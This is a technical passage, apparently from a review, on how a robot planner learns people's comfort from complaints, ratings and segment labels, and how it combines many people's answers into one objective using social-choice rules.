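The robot also has to estimate β, and the researchers found that it is safer to guess too low than too high. For a complaint, suppose the planner gives even odds that a path bothers someone, and the person's answer is right 70% of the time. A planner that assumes 70% reliability gains 0.12 bits on average. One that assumes 55% is too cautious but still gains 0.05 bits. One that assumes 95% becomes 95% certain after every answer, even though 30% of the answers are wrong. Its beliefs end up 0.35 bits worse on average than if it had ignored the person.

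A wrong β can also lead the robot to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, comparisons were very reliable (β = 10), emergency stops moderately reliable (β = 1) and demonstrations hardly reliable at all (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for every type of feedback underrated comparisons, and correcting β when choosing questions was particularly important. In another simulation, the robot assumed β = 10 for every type, but the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. In that case, using the right values mattered more when interpreting the answers than when choosing questions.

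Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people. Each participant gave four demonstrations and answered five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which were displayed on screen. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult by advancing the grid six steps per second and letting the marker keep sliding if the participant did not press a key. Comparisons had no time limit. For each reward function, the program estimated β from the participant's answers about the other four.

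Estimating β instead of assuming β = 1 improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and clearly improved learning when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no detectable difference when the robot used only comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. Each participant contributed five of the 35 trials, so the trials were not fully independent and the p-values may overstate the evidence.

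This calibration would be hard to repeat for comfort. Ghosal and colleagues could tell participants how many points each colour was worth and then count their mistakes, but nobody can tell a person how much a robot should bother them. A designer could instead have the robot drive the same path several times and see how often each person's answer changes. This would use up queries and would not detect people who are consistently wrong about what bothers them.

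### When a complaint is worth more than a rating

Neither paper compares complaints with graded ratings, but the same arithmetic applies. If both possible complaint answers are equally likely and the person gives the right one 95% of the time, the answer yields 0.71 bits. For ratings, assume that each of the six values is equally likely to be the right one, but that people give the right one only 60% of the time. A rating then yields 0.69 bits if their errors are spread evenly over the other five values, and 1.33 bits if they only ever miss by one level. A complaint is therefore the better choice when people use the scale almost arbitrarily, but not when they only hesitate between neighbouring values.

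Effort can change the result. Ghosal and colleagues leave it out of their calculation, while Jeon and colleagues say that it would be easy to include. *Beyond Labels* (2026) divides the expected information gain by a cost such as answering time. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also considers how likely the person is to answer in a given format. A simple combination of these ideas is

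value of a query = probability of an answer × expected information gain / cost.

The most information a rating can provide is 2.58 times the most a complaint can. If both take the same effort, the complaint is worth more once people are less than 39% as likely to give a rating as to complain. Studies of recommender systems suggest that there is a real trade-off between how detailed ratings are and how many people give. *How many bits per rating?* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) found that thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings had less predictive value than finer ones, although earlier research had found them quicker to give. *The Effect of Feedback Granularity* (2022) reports that, in most cases, even a small drop in the number of ratings mattered more than how fine the scale was.

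But each query also takes the time the robot needs to drive the path. Suppose that a run takes 60 seconds, a complaint takes 1 second and a rating takes 4. A complaint then provides 1 bit per second of answering time, and a rating provides 0.65. When the run is included, a complaint provides 0.016 bits per second and a rating provides 0.040. The robot should therefore usually ask for ratings if its time is the main constraint, but complaints become more attractive if the constraint is people's patience.

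Voluntary complaints have a further advantage because people who are content don't have to do anything. If 20 people each have a 10% chance of being bothered, an average run produces two button presses and up to 9.4 bits, or 4.7 bits per press. A six-level rating provides at most 2.58 bits on average. Most of the people in this example provide information by staying silent, so the advantage depends on whether the planner can trust silence. If people report only half of the paths that bother them, each person provides at most 0.19 bits per run instead of 0.47. All 20 together then provide at most 3.7 bits, less than two raters could.

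## Working out which part of the path caused the answer

Identifying which stretch of a path bothered someone would let a planner change that stretch and keep the rest. An answer about the whole path does not identify the stretch, but the planner can narrow it down by using the disc model's assumption that people react only to distance.

Under that model, silence means that every point of the path was far enough away, while a complaint means only that at least one point was too close. If a path has 20 waypoints, and therefore 19 segments, a complaint doesn't show which of the 19 were too close.

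The asymmetry is reversed when the planner wants to know where the person is, because a complaint then gives more information than silence. Suppose the planner knows that A's radius is 2 and that A is equally likely to be anywhere on the empty 20-by-20 floor. About 26% of the floor lies within 2 units of Path 1, the diagonal. A's complaint places A in that 26%, whereas silence would have placed A in the other 74%.

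A accepts Paths 2 and 3, so A must also be more than 2 units from both. Because all three paths share a start and a goal, this rules out only about the first 3 and last 4 units of Path 1 as the cause of the complaint. Any part of the middle three-quarters could still be the cause, although A's disc covers only a tenth of the path.

The robot could narrow down the cause by driving half of Path 1 and finishing the journey along a stretch that A has already accepted. If a single segment is the cause, repeated halving finds it among 19 segments in at most five more runs. However, each new path needs a connection that A has not yet judged, and a new complaint could be about that connection.

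### Locating people from ratings

The planner can use ratings to locate a person more precisely. If B's rating is known to worsen by one every 2 units, each rating from 1 to 4 places B in a band 2 units wide.

B gives Path 1 a 2, so B is between 4 and 6 units from the diagonal, in a strip on one side or the other. B gives Path 2 a 0, so B is less than 2 units from it. That rules out the upper-left strip, because Path 2 stays on the lower-right side of the diagonal. B gives Path 3 a 5, so B is at least 10 units from it. The positions that satisfy all three conditions form a patch of 5.7 square units around B's position at (14, 6).

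The table shows how much floor remains possible after each answer, in square units.

| Paths judged | Where A could be | Where B could be |
|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 105 (26%) | 73 (18%) |
| Paths 1 and 2 | 57 (14%) | 18 (4%) |
| Paths 1, 2 and 3 | 45 (11%) | 6 (1%) |

This calculation needs each person's separate answers, so it would not work with the weighted total that Zhou and colleagues use.

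Some ambiguities can remain. For example, someone at (6, 14), B's mirror image across the diagonal, would also rate Path 1 a 2, and driving Path 1 again would never distinguish the two. Driving Path 2 would distinguish them because it bends towards B.

The patch's accuracy also depends on the assumed ring width. If ratings worsened every 1 unit instead of every 2, a person at (9, 5), which is 5.1 units from B, would give the same three ratings as B, because the paths pass 2.83, 0.45 and 7.28 units from that person. A planner that does not know the width has to consider both possibilities.

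Movement makes old answers less useful. If B may have moved by up to 1 unit since rating Path 1, the band from 4 to 6 units becomes a band from 3 to 7, twice as wide. After a second such move it runs from 2 to 8.

If B moves far between ratings, the ratings can contradict each other. Suppose B rates Paths 1 and 2, walks to (6, 14) and then gives Path 3 a 0. No single position fits all three ratings, so the planner can at least detect that one of its assumptions is wrong. A smaller move is harder to detect because the ratings may still fit a plausible patch of positions that no longer contains B.

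### Labelling segments instead of paths

A designer can avoid some of this reasoning by asking about shorter pieces of the path. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) does this with Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). In reinforcement learning, a program improves a policy, its rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. In RLSF, the program is given the reward for doing the task but has to learn from feedback which behaviour is unsafe.

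An evaluator watches a whole trajectory, which the program then cuts into equal-length segments. The evaluator labels a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state (a state is the robot's situation and action at a single time step). The labels therefore have the same asymmetry as silence and complaints, because a safe label applies to every state in the segment but an unsafe label doesn't identify which states were unsafe.

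Let pₜ be the program's estimate of the probability that the state at step t is safe. The probability that the whole segment is safe is the product of these estimates. With y = 1 for a safe label and 0 for an unsafe one, the natural loss to minimise is

likelihood loss = −[y × sum of log pₜ + (1 − y) × log(1 − product of pₜ)].

This works badly for long segments. If every estimate starts at 0.5, the product over 500 steps is less than 10⁻¹⁵⁰, so changing one estimate has almost no effect on the loss for an unsafe segment. When Chirra and colleagues tried to minimise this loss directly, the gradients quickly vanished or exploded. They use a substitute:

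surrogate loss = −[y × sum of log pₜ + (1 − y) × sum of log(1 − pₜ)].

The change replaces "at least one state was unsafe" with "every state was unsafe". The program copies each segment's label to all its states and trains an ordinary classifier on the labeled states. The researchers prove that this surrogate loss is never smaller than the likelihood loss, so a low surrogate loss guarantees a low likelihood loss.

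### Where the wrong labels come from

If the evaluator makes no mistakes, copying a segment's label to each of its states only mislabels safe states. This happens whenever a safe state shares a segment with an unsafe one. Unsafe states are always labelled correctly because they never appear in a safe segment. For example, applying A's complaint to all of Path 1 mislabels the 90% of the path outside A's disc.

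More data can correct these errors. The best estimate under the surrogate loss is

p(state) = appearances in safe segments / all appearances,

and RLSF treats a state as unsafe if this is below one half. The start of Path 1 also appears in Paths 2 and 3, which A accepted, so it scores 2/3 and the method correctly treats it as safe. The middle of Path 1 appears in no accepted path and stays unsafe until the robot tries other routes across it.

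The correction fails when most paths draw a complaint. If 20 people each have an independent 10% chance of complaining about a path, 88% of paths would receive at least one complaint. If the label records only whether anyone complained, the shared start would score about 0.12, and the robot would learn to avoid a place that bothers nobody. Keeping a separate record for each person would prevent this error, because each person accepts 90% of the paths.

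RLSF therefore tends to overestimate danger. Chirra and colleagues prove that if the feedback covers every state, a policy that meets the safety limit under the learned labels also meets the true one. The proof relies on correct labels, but someone who overlooks an unsafe moment can make an unsafe state look safe.

### How well segment labels worked

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF in simulation, where a script with access to the true rules supplied all the feedback. The table compares RLSF's average over six runs with the best run of an algorithm that was given the rules from the start.

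| Task | Steps per label | Trajectories shown | Return, RLSF / rules known | Violations, RLSF / rules known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 890 | 36.4 / 45.3 | 1.9% / 0.4% of steps |
| Car Circle | 500 | 1,063 | 9.4 / 14.3 | 0.5% / 0.8% of steps |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 4,170 | 2,783 / 2,947 | 0.05% / 0.16% of steps |
| Point Goal | 1 | 7,892 | 24.7 / 26.2 | cost 35.1 / 34.2 (limit 40) |

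Return is the total reward for the task. In the two Circle tasks, a robot earns reward by circling but must stay between two boundaries. In Walker2d, a simulated walker must keep below a speed limit, and in Point Goal, a robot must reach a target without hitting obstacles.

In the first three tasks, each label covered a whole trajectory, yet RLSF still learned to rarely break the rules. Working out which states were responsible for a bad label appears to help. In Point Circle, two alternative methods that steered the policy towards good trajectories and away from bad ones broke the rule in 11% and 35% of steps, even though they received feedback on every trajectory.

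In Point Goal, contact with the small obstacles is so brief that a long unsafe segment consists mostly of safe states, and performance fell considerably when the researchers used longer segments. The result in the table required a label for every step, or about 7.9 million labels at 1,000 steps per trajectory. That is too many for a person to supply, so they have to come from a script.

A complaint about a robot crossing a room is more like Point Goal than Walker2d, because the robot usually passes each person only briefly. The robots in these tests could also sense nearby obstacles. A planner that cannot sense people could learn only which floor positions cause complaints, and it would have to relearn them when people moved.

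### What later methods changed

Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) return in *TraCeS* to the likelihood that Chirra and colleagues found unworkable. Their model estimates the probability that a trajectory is still acceptable, and each step multiplies that probability by a factor between 0 and 1. The model adds logarithms instead of multiplying small numbers, and it limits how far one step can lower the total. It also has a memory, so the blame for a step can depend on earlier ones, which would suit someone who tolerates one close pass but not three.

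The comparison with RLSF is mixed. In one version of Car Circle, TraCeS had an average cost of 11.3 against a limit of 25, while RLSF averaged 33.8 and used almost twice as many labelled trajectories. In Walker2d, RLSF had a higher reward (2,798 against 2,211) and a much lower cost, but it used 15,227 labelled trajectories, compared with 5,735 for TraCeS. With only 1,000 labelled trajectories per run, TraCeS kept its average cost below the limit in all 12 tasks.

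Low and colleagues also ran a small test with a human annotator, who labelled 100 trajectories in each of three runs according to whether a simulated animal fell over. TraCeS avoided falls more often than RLSF. However, discomfort is often harder for an observer to see than a fall.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) found that RLSF could become far too cautious. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, its cost was only 8.2, but its return was 5.8. Their method, which learns from comparisons between trajectories as well as safety labels, had a return of 23.4 at a cost of 18.5. They attribute RLSF's caution to overestimating the danger in segments. Chirra and colleagues got a much better result on a similar task, but they used single-step labels and a looser cost limit.

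Another option is to let people stop the robot partway along its path. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a supervisor does this at the first unsafe moment. A stop gives more information than a complaint at the end because it implies that everything before it was acceptable. The program then learns to predict from the beginning of a trajectory whether a stop will follow, and it assigns blame to the steps where the predicted chance of a stop rises.

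In simulated driving and arm movement, this cut violations to roughly a fifth. When the researchers moved the stops by up to 15 steps, as a slow or hasty supervisor might, violations rose less than with the two alternatives they tested. But the method finds steps that tend to precede trouble, which may not be the steps that cause it. If a robot always passes a doorway before bothering someone at a desk, the method may assign some of the blame to the doorway.

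### Marking the bad parts of a planned path

In *Motion Planning via Bayesian Learning in the Dark* (2021), Quintero-Peña, Chamzas and colleagues at Rice University ask people to mark parts of a path before the robot moves. Their method, BLIND, is for robots that can see only some of the obstacles around them. In the test problem, a robot arm has to reach into a box, but its camera sees only the front. A person who can see the whole box looks at the planned movement and either accepts it or marks each segment as good or bad.

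BLIND starts with a roadmap, a network of hand positions from earlier reaching movements. Every link in the network has a weight. BLIND finds the route from start to goal with the lowest total weight, then plans a full arm movement that passes through the hand positions on that route and avoids the obstacles the robot knows about. If the person rejects the plan, BLIND changes the weights and tries again.

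The reward for a link, which is the negative of its cost, is a weighted sum of five features. Three describe its position, and two record whether it lies in a region the camera has seen. BLIND learns the weights from the person's marks using

P(good mark) = exp(αQ) / Z

P(bad mark) = 1 − exp(αQ) / Z.

Here Q is the total reward from taking that link and then the best route to the goal, α sets how strongly the marks depend on Q, and Z is a normalising constant. The program multiplies these probabilities across all marked segments and samples weights that make the marks likely. Because links share features, a bad mark on one segment can also lower the reward for similar segments elsewhere.

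The researchers created 100 problems by shifting and rotating the box. A collision checker with complete information about the box took the place of the person, and an attempt failed if it needed more than ten queries.

| Method | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, new random start each time | 7.88 | 24% |
| Roadmap with random costs | 6.33 | 67% |
| Roadmap with a large penalty on each bad segment | 3.63 | 87% |
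| BLIND | 2.96 | 86% |

The marks clearly helped, since both methods that used them outperformed random costs. The evidence for BLIND's probability model is weaker. A simple penalty on the bad segments succeeded just as often, and the difference of 0.67 queries between the two methods is small compared with standard deviations of about 3.2.

The group published a later account in *Human-Guided Motion Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2022). The approach's main benefit for people in a room may be that an observer can reject a bad path before anyone experiences it. However, comfort is harder to judge from a plan than collisions are, and an observer who can see a hidden obstacle may still not know what would bother someone at a desk.

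### Whole paths, segments or a map of people

People do the least work when they judge the whole path, because they only press a button or give a rating once per run. If the planner uses these answers only to rank the paths it has tried, it needs no assumption about distance, and C's complaint about a blocked view counts as much as A's complaint about a robot that came too close. This takes more runs, because a complaint doesn't show how to improve the path.

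Segment labels give that direction but take more effort, because someone who judges all 19 segments of a 20-waypoint path has to watch the whole journey and give 19 answers. The labels do not require discs, and C could mark the segment that crosses the line of sight to the screen. But they assume the cause lies somewhere on the path. If the robot simply takes too long, or passes too many times, no single segment is the cause and the planner may alter a harmless one.

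A map of people needs only whole-path answers and can predict reactions to paths the robot has never driven, but it depends most heavily on the geometry. If the planner assumes a radius of 2, it will take C's complaint about the blocked view to mean that C is within 2 units of the diagonal, when C is 3.54 units away. Steering to the lower right of the diagonal would then seem to give C more room, but it would bring the robot closer. Ratings can mislead the planner in the same way if it is wrong about whether a person wants the robot near or far. The planner can limit the damage by using the map only to suggest the next path and judging that path by people's answers.

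The robot could also learn about segments with fewer questions by asking "which part?" only when someone complains, since silence needs no follow-up. With 20 people who each have a 10% chance of complaining, that means about two follow-up questions per run, compared with 380 answers if everyone judged all 19 segments. Luo and colleagues test a version in which people report the offending part. Their search can also change some waypoints on either side of it, partly because people may not remember the exact spot.

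## Turning many people's answers into one objective

A search needs one score per path, but a room full of people gives many. Zhou and colleagues add the answers together. If P is the path the robot drives, the total is

F(P) = number of complaints + λ × sum of ratings

and lower is better. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much one rating level counts relative to one complaint. In the three-person example, A and C complain if the robot comes within 2 units, and B, who is waiting for supplies, gives a rating from 0 to 5.

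| Path | A | C | B's rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (diagonal) | complaint | none | 2 | 1 + 2λ |
| 2 (via (12, 6)) | none | complaint | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (via (4, 14)) | none | none | 5 | 5λ |

For any positive λ, Path 1 is worse than Path 2, which causes the same number of complaints and serves B better. Path 3 beats Path 2 when 5λ is less than 1, so the choice changes at λ = 0.2 even if everyone's answers stay the same. The robot avoids disturbing C and stays 11 units from B if λ is 0.1, but disturbs C to reach B if λ is 0.3.

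The route via (16, 5) satisfies all three people and scores 0 whatever λ is. λ matters only when no available route satisfies everyone, so we assume for now that a parked trolley blocks this one.

### What λ decides

Zhou and colleagues describe λ as a way to ensure fairness between the two groups, but they do not define fairness or report a value for λ. Leaving λ out of the formula would still be a choice about how to weight the groups, because it is equivalent to setting λ = 1. A rater on a scale from 0 to k could then move the total k times as far as a complainer could. For example, B could add 5 points and A only 1.

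Fairness could mean giving each person the same maximum influence, which requires λ = 1/k, or 0.2 here. It could also mean giving each group the same maximum influence. With 20 complainers and 5 raters, that requires λ = 20/25, or 0.8. (If the paper's labels instead mean 5 complainers and 20 raters, λ would be 0.05.) The two definitions also give different results in the three-person example, where equal influence per person makes Paths 2 and 3 tie, while equal influence per group requires λ = 0.4 and selects Path 2.

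Neither idea accounts for what people have at stake. C might be doing delicate work that an interruption would ruin, while B might be waiting for paper clips, or the reverse. Choosing λ is therefore an ethical decision about how much each person's discomfort counts. More queries cannot settle it, because they show how each person reacts but not how one person's reaction compares with another's.

A single λ also treats all raters alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Social Choice Theory* points out that adding up grades makes sense only if a grade means the same thing to everyone, but some people are tougher graders than others. Someone who gives a slight delay a 4 has more influence on the robot than someone who gives it a 2.

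People could also exaggerate on purpose. If λ is 0.3 and B would honestly rate Path 3 a 3, Path 3 scores 0.9, which is low enough to beat Path 2. By reporting a 5, B raises Path 3's score to 1.5 and gets Path 2 instead. The median rating would limit this, because a rater who is already above the median cannot raise it by going higher. But the median of five ratings can stay at 0 while two people get no service.

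### What each rule assumes about people

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, distinguishes several ways of comparing people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three that matter here:

- A unit comparison relates the sizes of two people's gains or losses, for example by finding that B gains twice as much from a change as C loses. Adding scores requires this.
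- A level comparison identifies which of two people is worse off. Helping the worst-off person requires this.
- A zero comparison establishes whether someone is above or below a meaningful threshold. Counting the people below the threshold requires only this.

Luo and colleagues minimise the number of complaints. They need to assume less than Zhou and colleagues do for their total, only that a complaint marks the same threshold for everyone. However, a complaint from someone who is mildly annoyed counts as much as one from someone who is badly frightened.

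Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, describe a broad consensus that comparing people's wellbeing requires outside value judgements. They instead look for a factual basis for comparison in a common unit of utility, the number that represents a person's preferences. If giving anyone t more units of some good always raises their utility by t, that good can serve as the unit for everyone.

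A shift in the robot's path could not serve as a common unit for A and B, because moving the path closer to both would help one and bother the other. Money might, if everyone valued it in the required way, but complaints and ratings contain no information about money. There may also be several common units, and the ranking of the options can depend on which one is used. Caradonna and Raines conclude that choosing between them requires further economic or ethical considerations.

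### Comparing the rules on one example

Adding a fourth path shows how much the rule matters. Path 4 is a slightly bent diagonal through (10.5, 9.5) that passes just far enough from A to avoid a complaint. It stays 2.93 units from C, who also does not complain, and 4.95 units from B, who rates it 2.

| Rule | Best of Paths 1–3 | Best of Paths 1–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total with λ = 0.1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with λ = 1 | 2 | 2 |
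| Ratings divided by 5, then added | 2 and 3 tie | 4 |
| No complaints allowed, then lowest rating | 3 | 4 |
| Worst-off person, ratings divided by 5 | all tie | 4 |
| Undominated, comparing each person | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| Undominated, comparing the two group totals | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 |

Zhou and colleagues note in the shortened version of their paper that the function they minimise could be any real-valued function. Their search could therefore use any of the rules that produce a single score.

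### Rescaling the ratings

Dividing ratings by 5, which is the same as setting λ to 0.2, puts every answer between 0 and 1 and so gives each person the same maximum influence. It does not establish that a rating of 5 is as bad as a complaint.

The rescaled numbers can be interpreted as probabilities. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) mentions a similar interpretation, in which a score measures how certain someone is to like an option. B's rating of 2 would then mean a 40% chance that B is dissatisfied, and the total would be the expected number of dissatisfied people. A designer could test this interpretation by asking raters whether they would also have complained.

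Relative utilitarianism goes further and uses each person's own range. As *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) defines it, the method rescales each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 over all the alternatives and then adds the results. For ratings where lower is better, the formula is

rescaled rating = (rating − person's lowest) / (person's highest − person's lowest).

Rescaling each person's ratings to the same range corrects for raters who use only part of the scale, but it also magnifies small concerns. If someone's ratings vary only between 0 and 1, their 1 counts as much as someone else's 5. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected to rescaling on similar grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with one person who is content with cheap food and another who is satisfied only by caviar. It is not obviously fair to treat the two as equally well off when each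 gets what they want.

Personal rescaling can also make the choice between two paths depend on a third. Suppose a colleague stands beside B and gives the same ratings as B, and the robot can choose among Paths 2, 3 and 4. Their ratings of 2 for Path 4 each become 0.4, so the robot chooses Path 4, which scores 0.8, over Path 2, which scores 1 because of C's complaint. Now suppose a closed door rules out Path 3, which was losing anyway. Their highest remaining rating is 2, which becomes 1, so Path 4 scores 2 and the robot switches to Path 2. *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control* (2010) describes an election in which removing a candidate changes the winner in the same way.

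This is awkward for a search that tries new paths one at a time, because one terrible path could change the ranking of all the earlier ones. Dividing by the scale's fixed maximum avoids the problem.

Missing answers make it less reliable to rescale each person's ratings separately. Suppose higher ratings mean worse paths, and one person rates two paths 0 and 1 while another rates two different paths 3 and 5. After rescaling, the path rated 1 gets the worst possible score and the path rated 3 gets the best, even if both people would prefer the path rated 1. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proves more generally that, under its assumptions, methods that rescale each voter's scores separately and then combine them option by option cannot always respect an order on which all voters agree.

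### Putting complaints first

A designer may decide that good service never justifies disturbing someone. The robot then considers only paths without complaints and picks the one with the best ratings. Among the first three paths, it picks Path 3, which leaves B with a 5. If Path 4 is also available, the robot picks that instead, and B gets a 2.

The weighted total can express nearly the same priority as a strict ban. With five raters, the ratings add up to at most 25, so any λ below 0.04 makes one complaint outweigh all the ratings combined. But if every path bothers someone, a strict ban leaves the robot with no path, while the weighted total with a small λ still gives a path with the fewest complaints.

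Either version gives complainers a lot of power. Under a strict ban, one person who sits beside the only doorway and objects to every robot could end the deliveries. With a small λ, that person's complaint would count equally against every route and so would not affect the choice, but someone near one of two doorways could, by complaining, send the robot on a route that serves none of the raters.

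### Helping the worst-off person

Another approach is to minimise the worst score anyone gives. This follows an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that a fair arrangement gives priority to the worst off. The rule still requires a way to compare complaints with ratings. On the raw scores, Path 2 beats Path 4, because Path 2's worst score is C's complaint, which counts as 1, and Path 4's is B's rating of 2. If the ratings are divided by 5, Path 4 wins with a worst score of 0.4.

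Judging a path only by its worst-off person works poorly with complaints. A complaint is the lowest possible rescaled score, so a path that bothers one person ties with a path that bothers twenty. Comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on would break most ties.

*Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (Adachi, Chau and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule between taking the sum and considering only the worst-off person. It sorts people from worst off to best off and gives them weights of 1, g, g² and so on, where g (ρ in the paper) is at most 1. At g = 1 everyone counts equally, and as g approaches 0 only the worst-off person counts.

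Suppose a second colleague joins B, so three people rate Path 4 a 2. On the rescaled scores, Path 4 scores 0.4 × (1 + g + g²) and Path 2 scores 1. (The rule also divides by the sum of the weights, which is the same for both paths.) Path 4 wins if g is below about 0.82. Above that, Path 2 wins because three moderate disappointments outweigh one complaint. Adachi and colleagues leave the choice of g to a facilitator, who still has to make the ethical decision.

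One method learns a separate utility for each person from pairwise choices. This avoids adding raw grades, but it compares people in another questionable way, by how consistently they choose. In its model, a utility difference of 1 means that someone picks the better option 73% of the time, and a difference of 2.9 means 95%. A consistent person therefore gets about three times the influence of one who wavers, even if both care equally about the result.

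Adachi and colleagues also show that how people answer can matter as much as how a designer combines the answers. They prove that unless everyone has the same favourite, no rule in the broad class they consider can always give the same result when people influence one another. In one two-person example, one person's public answers give 60% of the weight to the other's wishes, which moves the apparent best option from 0.82 to 0.38 on the axis of options. A count of complaints could be distorted in the same way if people in a room can hear each other complain. Adachi and colleagues use a few private votes to estimate the influence and correct the public votes.

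Aiming for equality instead of the best result for the worst-off can leave everyone worse off. *Fair navigation planning* (Brandão, 2020) simulated a rescue drone searching for people in Oxford. Requiring the drone to find equal numbers of men and women could lower both groups' chances of being found, compared with matching the city's actual proportions. Similarly, a rule that only minimised differences between A, B and C would accept a path that all three hated equally.

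### Keeping several paths for a person to choose from

A designer can also postpone the decision. One path dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Paths that no other path dominates are called Pareto-optimal. Path 4 dominates Path 3, because it gives B a better rating without bothering anyone. It does not dominate Path 2, which B prefers and C dislikes. Someone responsible for the room could then choose between Paths 2 and 4. Brandão recommends showing decision-makers the trade-offs in this way, so that they weigh the conflicting goals explicitly.

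The list depends on which scores the designer compares. If the designer compares paths person by person, neither Path 2 nor Path 3 dominates Path 1, because C prefers Path 1 to Path 2 and B prefers it to Path 3. If the designer compares only the number of complaints and the sum of the ratings, Path 2 dominates Path 1. With 25 people, a person-by-person comparison could leave almost every path on the list, because most changes are bad for at least one person. If 20 of those people can complain and 5 give ratings, comparing the two totals leaves at most 21 combinations of totals, one for each possible number of complaints from 0 to 20.

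Trying many values of λ may not find every undominated path. For example, three paths might draw 2, 1 and 0 complaints and have ratings that sum to 0, 4 and 5. All three are undominated, and their totals are 2, 1 + 4λ and 5λ. The middle path has a lower total than the first only if λ is below 0.25, and a lower total than the last only if λ is above 1, so no λ gives it the lowest total.

In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) show the same problem for a robot balancing path length against distance from obstacles. They recommend minimising the largest weighted score instead of the sum, with a small extra term to break ties. If each complaint counts 4 and each rating level counts 1, the three paths above score 8, 4 and 5, so the method chooses the second. With suitable weights, it can reach every undominated path.

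Weighted maximization can also be slow. Wilde and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard on a network of possible routes, so no efficient general algorithm is known. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) aims to reduce the computing time. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) builds the whole undominated set in one search, so the planner need not start again for each set of weights.

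These planners can calculate the scores themselves, but a robot that relies on human answers has to ask people about each new path. If it records complaints and ratings separately, though, it doesn't need to ask again to list the undominated paths among those it has already tried.

Other robots that serve several users use more than scores. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a method that detects a conflict when one user likes an option that another dislikes, then weighs the users' arguments to choose which preference to follow. The method needs users' reasons, which bandit feedback does not include.

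Fairness may also depend on earlier trips. If the robot drives Path 2 every day, C complains every day and the daily total stays at 1. Alternating between Paths 2 and 4 would share the burden between B and C, but a total for a single run doesn't capture that benefit. Researchers have studied how robots should divide their attention and help among people, although *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) notes that the field still lacks a general framework for modelling how fair people think a robot is.

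### The corrected path and the full objective

Zhou and colleagues' search does not minimise the total alone. For a reference trajectory x and its corrected trajectory m(x), it minimises

objective(x) = F(m(x)) + ρ × ‖x − m(x)‖ + τ × length(m(x)).

The tracking error ‖x − m(x)‖ measures how far the planner had to move the waypoints. It is the square root of the sum of all squared coordinate differences. The weights ρ (rho) and τ (tau) set how strongly the objective penalizes tracking error and length, and Zhou and colleagues report no values for them either. Only F requires people's answers, and it depends on m(x) because people can only judge the path the robot actually drives.

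However, this correction can make the search test the same path more than once. Suppose the optimiser controls the sideways position of one waypoint and an obstacle occupies positions −1 to 1. If the planner returns the nearest free position, requests for 0.2 and 0.5 both become 1. People would see the same path twice, and the second query would be largely wasted.

The tracking penalty distinguishes the two requests. It is 0.8ρ for the request for 0.2, 0.5ρ for the request for 0.5, and zero for a direct request for 1. The search therefore learns to propose paths the planner can follow, and different proposals are more likely to produce different paths.

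### When the tracking penalty changes the best path

Zhou and colleagues claim that the tracking penalty leaves the solution unchanged. If we ignore length, the claim holds when the planner exactly reproduces one of the corrected paths with the lowest total. Call that total v. The penalty is never negative, so the penalised objective cannot fall below v. The reproduced path has no tracking error, so its penalised objective equals v. Every solution of the penalised problem must then also have a total of v.

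Zhou and colleagues assume that such a path exists whenever the planning problem is feasible. Luo and colleagues, who use the same penalty, state that no planner is guaranteed to return the best path unchanged, so the penalised problem may not be equivalent to the original.

The planners in both papers give a specific reason for doubt. They minimise control effort as well as tracking error, so they may alter a reference that the robot could have followed perfectly. Take a robot that makes a single move along a line. The optimiser requests a move of length r, and the planner chooses a move of length u to minimise

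25(r − u)² + 10u².

These are Luo and colleagues' weights for position and forward speed, with everything else left out. The minimum is at u = 5r/7, so the robot covers only 71% of the requested distance. Shortening the full move slightly saves effort in proportion to the reduction but adds almost nothing to the squared tracking error. The planner therefore falls short unless the request is to stay still or a limit, such as a minimum speed, prevents it.

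The gap remains even if the robot replans at every step. In the same simplified model, a robot following a reference that moves at constant speed ends up 0.4 of a step behind it. Luo and colleagues' obstacle penalty can also push a path sideways when the path is already clear of obstacles.

This can change the solution. Suppose someone complains unless the single move brings the robot at least 3.5 units closer. To avoid the complaint, the optimiser has to request a move of at least 4.9 units, which produces a tracking error of 1.4. Staying still produces no tracking error and one complaint. The penalised scores are therefore 1.4ρ for moving and 1 for staying. If ρ is above 0.71, staying has the lower score, so the search selects it even though moving would have satisfied everyone.

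If e is the tracking error for a reference that leads to the best path, the penalty can raise the people's total by at most ρ × e. When the total counts only complaints, which are whole numbers, the penalty cannot add a complaint as long as ρ × e is less than 1. When the total also includes ratings, with λ = 0.2, it can change in steps of 0.2, so ρ × e has to be less than 0.2.

Luo and colleagues give complaints a weight of 10 and tracking error a weight of 1, so their settings would make the robot move in this example. Zhou and colleagues do not report ρ or their planner's effort weights, so we cannot tell how much the penalty could affect their results. They do find that the penalty improves the search, which may justify a small bias.

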